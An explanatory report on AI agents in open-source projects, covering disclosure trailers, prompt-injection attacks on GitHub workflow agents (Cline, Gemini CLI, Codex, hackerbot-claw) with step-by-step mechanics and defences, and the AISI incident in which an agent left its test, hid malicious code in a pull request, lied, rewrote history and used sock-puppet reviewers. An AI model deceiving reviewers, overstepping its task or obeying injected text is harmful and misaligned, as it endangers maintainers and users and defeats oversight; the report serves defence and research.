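- **Co-authored-by** gives a second author's name and email address. People used it to credit one another before coding agents existed, and GitHub displays the co-author next to the main author. Some coding agents now add themselves this way automatically.
- **Assisted-by** normally means that a person made the change with help from the named tool.
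- **Generated-by** normally means that the tool produced most or all of the substance.

These meanings are conventions, since Git treats a trailer as ordinary text and projects can define the terms as they like. If the contributor pastes the bug report into a chatbot and submits the answer after a few corrections, she could reasonably use any of the three.

Even an accurate commit trailer omits most of what a reviewer would want to know, such as which lines the tool wrote and what instructions it had. The trailer can be identical whether a person accepted one suggested line or an agent worked entirely alone.

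Trailers depend on honesty because whoever writes the commit message controls them. A contributor can delete the line, turn it off in the tool's settings or credit a tool that had no part in the work. Mistakes are also common. ProofOfConcept's commit of 25 March names the agent as the author and again, with a slightly different spelling, as the co-author. An automated count that treats the two spellings as different names could record two contributors.

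Contributors may also have a reason to leave the line out. If maintainers reject labelled changes more readily or review them more slowly, people who disclose an agent's help are worse off than people who hide it. A project that wants honest trailers therefore has to be careful how it treats contributors who include them.

Williamson ran into the same limit at Fedora. Before he heard the claim about stolen credentials, he had asked the contributor to mark generated explanations clearly unless a human expert had carefully reviewed and edited them. The request was sensible for a cooperative operator, but it could not stop someone using the account without permission.

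The "Reviewed-by" line naming Overstreet is also only text. It is more believable than most trailers because he runs the project and would probably notice and object if someone used his name falsely. Most claims about an agent's involvement have no such check, and often only the operator knows whether they are true.

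## What can go wrong when an agent can write to the repository?

Many projects also run their own agents. Because the maintainers operate these agents, they know each one's model and instructions and can switch it off. They also choose its permissions, but several projects have found that strangers could use those permissions too.

### Jobs and permissions

Maintainers mostly install agents to cope with the volume of incoming work. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) lists sorting issues, labelling pull requests, answering users' questions and drafting release notes among the common jobs. On GitHub, an automated workflow usually starts the agent when somebody opens an issue or pull request, and gives it a token, a temporary password for the repository. The permissions the token needs depend on the job.

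| Job | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Triage: labelling, answering and closing issues | Write access to issues |
| Review: commenting on proposed changes | Read access to the code and write access to pull requests |
| Fixing: preparing a change and proposing it | Write access to code and pull requests |
| Merging | Write access to code, including the main branch |
| Releasing | A credential for the registry where users get the package |

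GitHub uses the same permission for pushing a fix and merging it, so a token that lets an agent save its work on a side branch also lets it change the main branch, unless the project has protected that branch.

Vercel uses agents for most of these steps in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. Vercel then set up separate agents to triage reports, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, though a person still merges the result. Four weeks later, Vercel said the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. These figures don't show how many issues the agents closed correctly.

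Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says his team comes to trust a particular combination of agent and prompt after seeing it fix the same kind of bug many times. Vercel can rely on that record more than it could on the record of an unknown contributor's agent, because it knows when its own agent's model or prompt changes.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, has given its agents a smaller role. Some of its projects use GitHub's Copilot and a tool called CodeRabbit to comment on proposed changes. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* explains that only maintainers could request Copilot reviews, so the community began introducing CodeRabbit in mid-2026 to review pull requests automatically. Both tools needed tuning. One project, Agent-Sandbox, labels pull requests that have unresolved comments from AI tools. Supporters of a new tool must first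 find maintainers willing to try it in selected repositories.

### How a stranger's text becomes an action

An agent that sorts issues has to read what strangers write, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. An attack on a typical triage agent would go like this:

1. A maintainer sets up a workflow that runs the agent on every new issue.
2. A stranger opens an issue that contains an instruction meant for the agent.
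3. GitHub starts a temporary machine and gives the workflow its token and any other secrets it uses.
4. The workflow copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainer's instructions.
5. The model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction and uses one of its tools to carry it out.
6. GitHub allows the action because the workflow's token permits it. The stranger's own lack of access makes no difference.

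A maintainer who opens the issue may still not see the instruction. Microsoft (2026) found attempts in public repositories that hid the instruction in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display but the model receives.

A stranger's text can do harm even when the agent has no useful tools, if a later script trusts the agent's answer. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 public workflows that used AI and judged 496 of them (3.7%) to be exploitable. In 84.5% of the 496, a stranger's text could influence a later script through the model's answer, and in 20.8% it could steer an agent directly (some workflows had both weaknesses). An attacker could exploit most of the 496 just by opening an issue.

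Wang and colleagues checked the 496 workflows by reading them, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. The tool that found the workflows also misses some cases. Another 362 workflows had a similar path from a stranger's text to a model but also had an effective guard, such as a rule that only people with write access could start the agent. The guard usually came with the ready-made component that ran the agent, and maintainers rarely added one themselves.

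### A worked example

Suppose the maintainers of the library with the date bug install a triage agent. They are in a hurry, so they give it write access to code and issues, the token for publishing releases, and a shell, which lets it run any command on the temporary machine. They then remove these powers one at a time. Each row of the table keeps the restrictions from the rows above it.

| Change | The worst that a hostile issue could probably do |
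|---|---|
| None | Publish a tampered release to every user |
| Move the publishing token to a separate release job | Change the main code, which the next release would include |
| Protect the main branch and release tags, and require a person's approval for changes | Propose a harmful change that the reviewer might miss |
| Make the token read-only for code | Run commands on the temporary machine, steal the key that pays for the model, or tamper with files that other jobs reuse |
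| Remove the shell and let the agent read only the issue | Close or mislabel issues and post false answers |
| Let the agent output only one of five labels, which a script checks and applies | Apply the wrong label |

Even the last version costs money to run, and an attacker could run up the bill by opening thousands of issues.

An agent that can't change the code, as in the fourth row, can be more dangerous than it looks. The coding tool Cline had almost exactly this arrangement.

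### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent's token could read the code and write to issues, but the agent could also run shell commands.

GitHub lets the workflows in a repository share a cache of files so they don't have to download the same packages each time. Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from this cache and had access to the publishing tokens. Someone who got the triage agent to run a command could plant tampered packages in the cache and wait for the release job to use them. The tokens were meant for early test versions but could also publish ordinary releases.

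Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* that he tried to reach Cline three more times before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone claiming to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced them all; the npm page it had checked listed no active tokens.

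On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated agent program, on the user's computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines (grith.ai)* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but whoever had the token could have published something much more harmful.

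The evidence that the attacker got the token through the triage agent is circumstantial, though fairly strong. LWN's item reports this route as fact. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses public logs to show that an account called "glthub-actions", a misspelling of GitHub's name, opened and closed a series of test issues at Cline over a period ending on 31 January. From that day until 3 February, Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release job. His own tool for demonstrating cache attacks can cause failures of this kind. He could not tell whether the intruder had started with the triage agent, but considered it the most obvious route.

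### The same weakness at Google and OpenAI

On 4 December 2025, before Cline's maintainers installed the agent, the security company Aikido published Daelman's account of the same kind of flaw, which it named PromptPwnd. One affected project was Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Google used a Gemini agent to sort the project's issues.

Limiting an agent to a few commands gives little protection if one of them can publish a secret that the agent can reach. The Gemini agent could run only a handful of commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but the workflow held several secrets, including the repository token and a key for Google's models. In a private copy of the project, using test credentials, Aikido's researchers got the agent to paste secrets into the text of an issue. In the public project, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the flaw within four days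 of Aikido's report.

Worty and Madder (2026), two researchers at the security company Depi, describe a more elaborate chain of exploits in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. On 11 November, with OpenAI's agreement, they explained how they had started with an issue-labelling agent and gained control of the pipeline that publishes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on npm. An injected instruction let them run code inside the labelling agent's sandbox, which is meant to contain whatever the agent runs. They then escaped from the sandbox, read secrets from the machine's memory and tampered with the cache. A criminal using the same chain could have put hostile code into a tool downloaded millions of times a month.

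This agent was meant only to suggest labels, which a separate job applied. Wang and colleagues had used the same workflow as their main example of the flaw, and OpenAI had acknowledged their report. An agent whose task is limited to labels can still cause more damage than a wrong label if the machine running it can do more.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for vulnerable workflows and attacked them. Its profile described it as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026, *hackerbot-claw*) examined seven targets and found that the account had run its own code in at least four. On 1 March the Open Source Security Foundation rated the threat as high in an advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, which Robinson (2026) sent to its mailing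 list.

Most of hackerbot-claw's attacks exploited careless workflows rather than AI agents. Some projects automatically ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's own permissions. Others inserted a branch name or filename into a command without checking it. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours and eventually stole a token that allowed changes to the code.

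Two of the targets had AI agents reading strangers' contributions. The code platform ambient-code used Claude to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with a hostile version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the attempt in its review and did not follow the instructions. The workflow also barred Claude from writing files or committing changes, so the attack would probably have failed even if Claude had followed them.

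The monitoring company Datadog ran an agent, which used Claude, to assign new issues to teams. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that an attacker opened two issues containing instructions for this agent, which followed neither. However, an ordinary flaw in another Datadog repository let the attacker run code and push a harmless commit to a new branch. The attacker could do no more with the stolen access because Datadog required pull requests for changes to the main branch, restricted changes to release tags and did not let workflows approve pull requests. The access also exposed no important secrets.

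The damage was far worse at Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. An attacker used a stolen access token to make its repository private, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions. Sharma attributes the theft to a pull request from hackerbot-claw on 28 February. But a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's logs, published on Stéphane Robert's blog, shows that someone misused the token about 15 hours before that pull request. Another account had opened and immediately closed a pull request earlier on 27 February. Either the same attacker used more than one account, or someone else stole the token first.

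Aqua replaced credentials after the February attack, but the intruders returned and published a tampered version of Trivy on 19 March. Robert's later timeline records compromised downloads on another service on 22 March. Aqua Security (2026) described the incident at the time as an evolving attack in which the intruders had regained access.

It is also unclear how autonomous hackerbot-claw was. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes an attacker who used OpenClaw to find victims, and links the campaign to a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier. A person may have chosen the targets or approved each attack. Speed matters more to a maintainer than autonomy, and conventional scripts can be fast too. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 someone sent at least 83 malicious posts to 61 repositories,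 most of them within 43 minutes. The posts targeted ordinary workflows that copied text into commands, and there was evidence that the commands had run in two cases.

### How well do models resist injection?

Claude followed Khan's instructions in his private copy of Cline's repository but did not follow the attacker's instructions at Datadog, so the model and the wording evidently matter. The most relevant tests are in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which ran real workflows in throwaway GitHub repositories and tried each attack five times.

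The newer models did well against hostile instructions in the text of an issue or pull request. The three Claude models resisted all four attacks they faced, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all four attacks that applied to it, while two smaller Gemini models failed to resist one each. GPT-4o mini, the oldest OpenAI model tested, followed the hostile instruction in both attacks it faced.

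Results were much worse when the instruction was in a configuration file. Coding agents commonly look in the repository for a file of project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md. If a workflow downloads a stranger's version of the project to review it, the agent may load the instruction file from that version as if the maintainers had written it. Seven of the nine models failed both attacks of this kind, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

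One attack added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that excluded that kind of code from the review. Claude raised only minor points and described the faulty code as properly handled. Without the instruction file, Claude found the flaw. Even an agent that can only post comments can therefore help a bad change get past a person who relies on its review.

If a model resists an attack in five runs, that is weak evidence that it is safe. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate for that attack could still be as high as 43%. An attacker can also keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that someone with 100 attempts would have a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% with only ten attempts.

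If the attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, about one in 400 would succeed. An attacker who made one attempt on each of 10,000 equally exposed projects would therefore expect to get into about 24 of them. There are enough public workflows to make this realistic. A GitHub search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that used Anthropic's component for running Claude, though many of them restrict who can start it.

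A strong result in one set-up may not hold in another. When Khan tested a copy of Cline's workflow, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the hostile command every time. All the models named here now have successors, and a project using the latest model probably has a much lower risk per attempt than Cline had. But nobody has shown that any model is reliable enough to have access to a publishing token.

### Damage without an attacker

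An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. If a maintainer asks it to get the tests passing, it might delete the failing test instead of fixing the bug, because that also satisfies the request as written. An agent told to close duplicate bug reports might close dozens that share an error message but have different causes.

The Fedora agent's mistaken bug closures and ProofOfConcept's faulty conversion tool were probably of this sort, since neither mistake needed a hostile instruction.

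More detailed instructions help, but a maintainer can't foresee every way an agent might satisfy a request badly. Limits on permissions protect against mistakes as well as attacks. If an agent can propose changes but not merge them, a reviewer has to approve the deletion of a failing test before it takes effect. A project can also have the agent list the issues it intends to close before it closes any.

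In the project behind Astro, a framework for building websites, the person who reports a bug checks the agent's proposed fix before the maintainers look at it, as MacManus describes. This catches fixes that don't solve the reporter's problem and takes almost no work from the maintainers. It wouldn't catch a fix that works for the reporter but breaks something else, and a hostile reporter could approve a harmful fix.

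### Remedies and their limits

Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine all three of these: text from strangers, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. A triage agent has to read strangers' text and usually has to change labels, so by this rule it should have no access to secrets.

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks made through pull requests and checked whether the agent could still handle five ordinary reviews.

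| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the repository token on the machine's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete instruction files from the stranger's copy | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted contributors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

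Keeping the token off the disk takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to do it. Running the agent only for trusted contributors blocked every attack, but it excludes newcomers, whose work often needs the most checking. It also doesn't protect against a hostile instruction file that the project has already merged. The result in the last row is less serious than it looks, because an agent that can only advise can't merge a bad change itself, but the attacks still corrupted its reviews or achieved their other aims.

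**Read-only tokens** prevent an agent from changing code directly, but not from leaking what it reads. Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, describes a flaw in workflows that used GitHub's own system for running agents. A stranger could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private ones. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. An agent that answers strangers in public should have access only to public data.

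An agent can run in an isolated job that has no access to secrets and passes only the agent's answer to another job. In an example from Hamsen and colleagues, an agent sorts pull requests into three categories. It can read one file and write one word to another, and a script rejects anything except the three permitted words. This check also addresses the weakness that Wang and colleagues found most often, in which a later script uses the model's answer without checking it.

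The isolation has to cover every tool. Microsoft found that Anthropic's component for GitHub kept secrets away from the agent's shell but not from its file-reading tool, which could read the key for the model. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it. Cline's shared cache and the sandbox escape in Codex also gave attackers a way to bypass the separation between jobs.

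Some projects instead try to separate the stranger's text from the instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. But Daelman reports that when any user could start Claude's workflow, an attacker could almost always leak a powerful token, even if Claude had fetched the text itself. This separation may help the model recognise the text as data, but a project would be unwise to rely on it alone.

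Protected branches contained the attack on Datadog, and they apply equally to a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. At Trivy, however, a stolen token let an attacker push a commit to the repository without a pull request. Maintainers should therefore check which tokens can bypass branch protection, and protect release tags as well as the main branch.

**Approval by a second person** can come before a merge or before the agent starts. A reviewer can stop a harmful change from being merged, but only if they notice it. A maintainer can also keep the agent from starting on a suspicious pull request, but once they approve a pull request, the agent is exposed to whatever its text contains. Datadog Security Labs suggests making privileged workflows wait until someone with write access adds a particular label, but cautions that this is not foolproof. Approval also takes up some of the time the agent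 was supposed to save.

**Separate release credentials** mean that an agent working on issues never runs in a job that can publish releases. Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a different package name, with tokens that could not publish to the ordinary package, and to stop using the cache in release jobs. Cline has since removed its triage agents, stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials that GitHub issues for each release. It now also tests whether old credentials have stopped working.

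Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented Cline's unauthorised release, because a stolen one is of little use a week later. They protect much less against an attacker who controls the release job while it is running and could use the new credential straight away.

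## Do agents try to get malicious code past human reviewers?

A person could have planned every attack described so far, but in July 2026 an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that nobody had directed it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, was running the agent, which was supposed to be attacking a simulated network.

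### The test

AISI measures how well models can break into computer systems with a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, this exercise compared two such networks and tested seven models over 122 runs.

AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters model developers use to block hacking. AISI did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the internet, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

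In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against using these totals to compare the models, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions, and most of the actions came from one agent. Counting runs is a little fairer. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, but the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

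### The pull request and the false reviewer

The worst run lasted about 34 hours. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent first failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and searched GitHub for software the machine might be downloading.

The agent chose myNetwork, an open-source project unrelated to AISI. It had searched for words connected with the exercise's theme, and the developer's email domain happened to appear in the test network's records of internet lookups. The agent planned to get malicious code merged, wait for a machine in the test to install the update, and take control of that machine. Since no machine in the test was waiting for myNetwork's updates, the plan could only have harmed outsiders.

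The pull request contained a working bug fix and hidden malicious code. If the maintainer had merged it, the malicious code could have reached anyone who worked on the project or later downloaded the program. The agent also emailed two developers under invented names. On another of the maintainer's projects, it opened an issue containing a prompt injection aimed at the maintainer's coding agent.

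Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports his account, based on an interview with Reuters. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote its change history to remove the evidence, and said the malicious code had been left in by accident after private testing. It kept pressing the maintainer to merge.

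The agent then used a sock puppet account, posing as a user of the program, to write that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. The first account thanked it for the "independent verification". According to a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would not look coordinated.

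This nearly worked on Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. AISI's timeline, which Willison also reproduces, shows that the agent briefly gained access to that environment, so the attack had a small effect outside the test. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

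The XZ Utils attacker also used false accounts to pressure the maintainer, but spent months sending good patches as well. The agent at myNetwork did nothing to build a reputation. Its accounts were new, and the only person vouching for its code was a stranger who had no record either. A reviewer who ignores praise from unknown accounts would have missed no useful information here.

AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice with preventing the worst outcomes, and says they did so only narrowly in several cases. Nobody at AISI was watching the agents' actions as they happened, and staff noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour.

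### Accounts left for other agents

AISI ran its agents in separate sessions with no intended way to communicate, but some found each other through GitHub. One agent publicly offered to work with any others attempting the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that one agent wrote rules for other agents in a shared repository, asking them to share solutions and not to use up GitHub's limits on automated requests.

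The sharing apparently extended across companies. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, citing OpenAI, reports that Sol's two unsanctioned actions were using a GitHub token that another AI agent had left accessible and trying to hide its activity behind a public service.

For a maintainer, this is an extreme form of account sharing. An account's earlier behaviour may come from one agent and its next comment from another that runs a different model and has no memory of the first. One agent may also have several accounts, as happened at myNetwork, so a maintainer can't tell from the number of accounts or their histories how many independent participants a discussion has. Blocking one account doesn't remove the others, and leaves any published instructions or tokens in place. AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what the agents had left behind.

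### Why did the agents leave the test?

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. AISI also made the task harder by mistake. In a number of runs, it gave the agents the prompt for the easier of the two networks, which led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

Anthropic gives this mistake more weight in its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published on 23 October 2026. Constantin reports the company's view that the faulty instructions made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. Anthropic does not treat this as an excuse, and calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not respect its developers' and operators' intentions.

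The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents left the test, because they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It may still have made them more likely to leave. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. Agents working on software projects will also sometimes have tasks they can't complete.

### Replaying the attack

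AISI's researchers later tested what information would have made the agent stop, using the summaries that agents rely on during long jobs. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent periodically replaces older text with a summary, and the agent continues from that.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious pull request, edited it, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the responses that would have come from GitHub and the test network, so no real person was at risk.

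Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each level, from no edits to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 edits. ("Continued" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one.)

They also interrupted the task to ask the model direct questions. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. With more edits, it gave that answer even more often, but it attacked just as before when it resumed the task.

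Finally, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 edits. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays. The plain instruction prevented far more attacks than the 16 pieces of evidence had, which supports giving agents explicit limits but not relying on them. With 25 replays, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Operators normally put such limits in the agent's main instructions, where they might work better than in a summary, but the replays did not test this.

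Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

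The researchers ran a total of 2,250 replays on ten models and counted 42% as continued attacks. In the rest, the models typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A project can't assume that an agent that abandons an attack will reverse its earlier actions or warn anyone.

### Did the agent believe its targets were simulated?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. This could have been a sincere mistake, since the rest of the network was simulated and a designer could have added a simulated developer. The agent's summaries also contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so later in the run it could have mistaken its own early guess for an established fact.

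But Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced those words with neutral ones in every replay, and the attacks continued. They prefer the explanation that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means reaching the conclusion that lets the task go on instead of the one that the evidence supports. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it repeatedly offered reasons like these for thinking not:

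| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a CLAUDE.md file | 90% | Many human developers use Claude |
| The test network had looked up GitHub and the maintainer's email provider | 86% | These are common services |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | So do the profiles of many real people |
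| The maintainer invites feedback or contributions | 49% | Open-source developers often do |
| The maintainer opens and merges pull requests quickly | 45% | This is normal for someone working with coding agents |

These are the marks of an ordinary small project in 2026, and Mythos 5 was treating them as signs of bait.

The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion should also have produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. As it got further into the task, it also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

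This makes it hard to argue that the agent made a purely innocent mistake. It doesn't establish that the agent "knew" the truth and lied to itself, which may not be a meaningful description of a language model anyway. The evidence is the model's answers and written reasoning, and neither is a reliable record of what caused its actions. The models also mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the agent may not have considered harm until a researcher asked about it.

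Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that at one point during the incident this smaller model appeared to refuse to continue, stating that it would not help with social engineering or account compromise. AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is better evidence that the plan looked like an attack to another model than that Mythos 5 thought its victims were real.

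The agent was deceiving someone, whatever it believed about the maintainer. It told Demir that the code was harmless after hiding malicious code in it, and it invented a reviewer who agreed.

Anthropic agrees with the diagnosis of motivated reasoning. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it attributed AISI's incident and a set of its own incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

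Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The Record reports that in one of them, an agent uploaded malware to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. These agents had more excuse than the one at AISI, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic nevertheless found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning during these incidents.

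The bias also makes agents harder to supervise. Operators often use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those incidents, because Mythos 5 described the attack as legitimate in its reasoning. An operator who checks only an agent's explanations could miss an attack for the same reason.

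### A hundred simulated challenges

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so AISI used an automated tool to create 100 different cybersecurity challenges. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the agent went towards attacking somebody else, such as an open-source maintainer. The steps ranged from looking up a possible victim to creating a false identity and trying to deliver malicious code. AISI again simulated everything outside the model.

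| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
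| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack. For example, it couldn't get past the checks on creating an account, so it might do worse on a platform with weaker checks. Opus 5.5 mostly said it objected to the attack itself. The rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its two successors, perhaps because the more capable models could overcome more of the practical obstacles.

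Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low. It reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before the test ended, and it had created a false identity in 27% of runs. A result of zero also doesn't show that a model never attacks. Even if Opus 5.5's 300 runs had been independent, a true rate of 1% would produce no attacks about one time in twenty. The runs were not fully independent, because they repeated the same 100 scenarios three times.

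### Better training or better at recognising tests?

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, both here and in Anthropic's own replays of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree mainly about why. One explanation is that Anthropic has improved its training, and the other is that the newer models more often detect an evaluation.

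AISI's researchers say they can't tell which it is. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models did both much more often. Based on the replays of the original incident, the researchers also suspect that Opus 5.5's good record is partly because it thought it might be under evaluation.

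The newer models' stated reasons for stopping fit either explanation, since a model that treats a task as a possible test of its conduct would likely also cite harm and scope. Better training remains plausible, as it would be surprising if Anthropic had learned of these failures and improved nothing. But a maintainer needs to know how a model behaves when it treats its work as unmonitored, and the low rates from these tests don't establish that.

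AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which covers tests before the model's release, reports that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. However, the 32% figure for Astra could be an overestimate. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would on the real GitHub. Suspecting a test of its conduct would make a model attack less. GPT-5.6 Sol called its tool results fabricated in 24% of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 10%.

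Still, the instructions did not permit the attacks, whether simulated or real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. They cite OpenAI's finding that agents doing real work inside the company referred to being in a simulation in their reasoning in 0.76% of cases, which would amount to 7,600 in every million.

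### The RubyGems campaign

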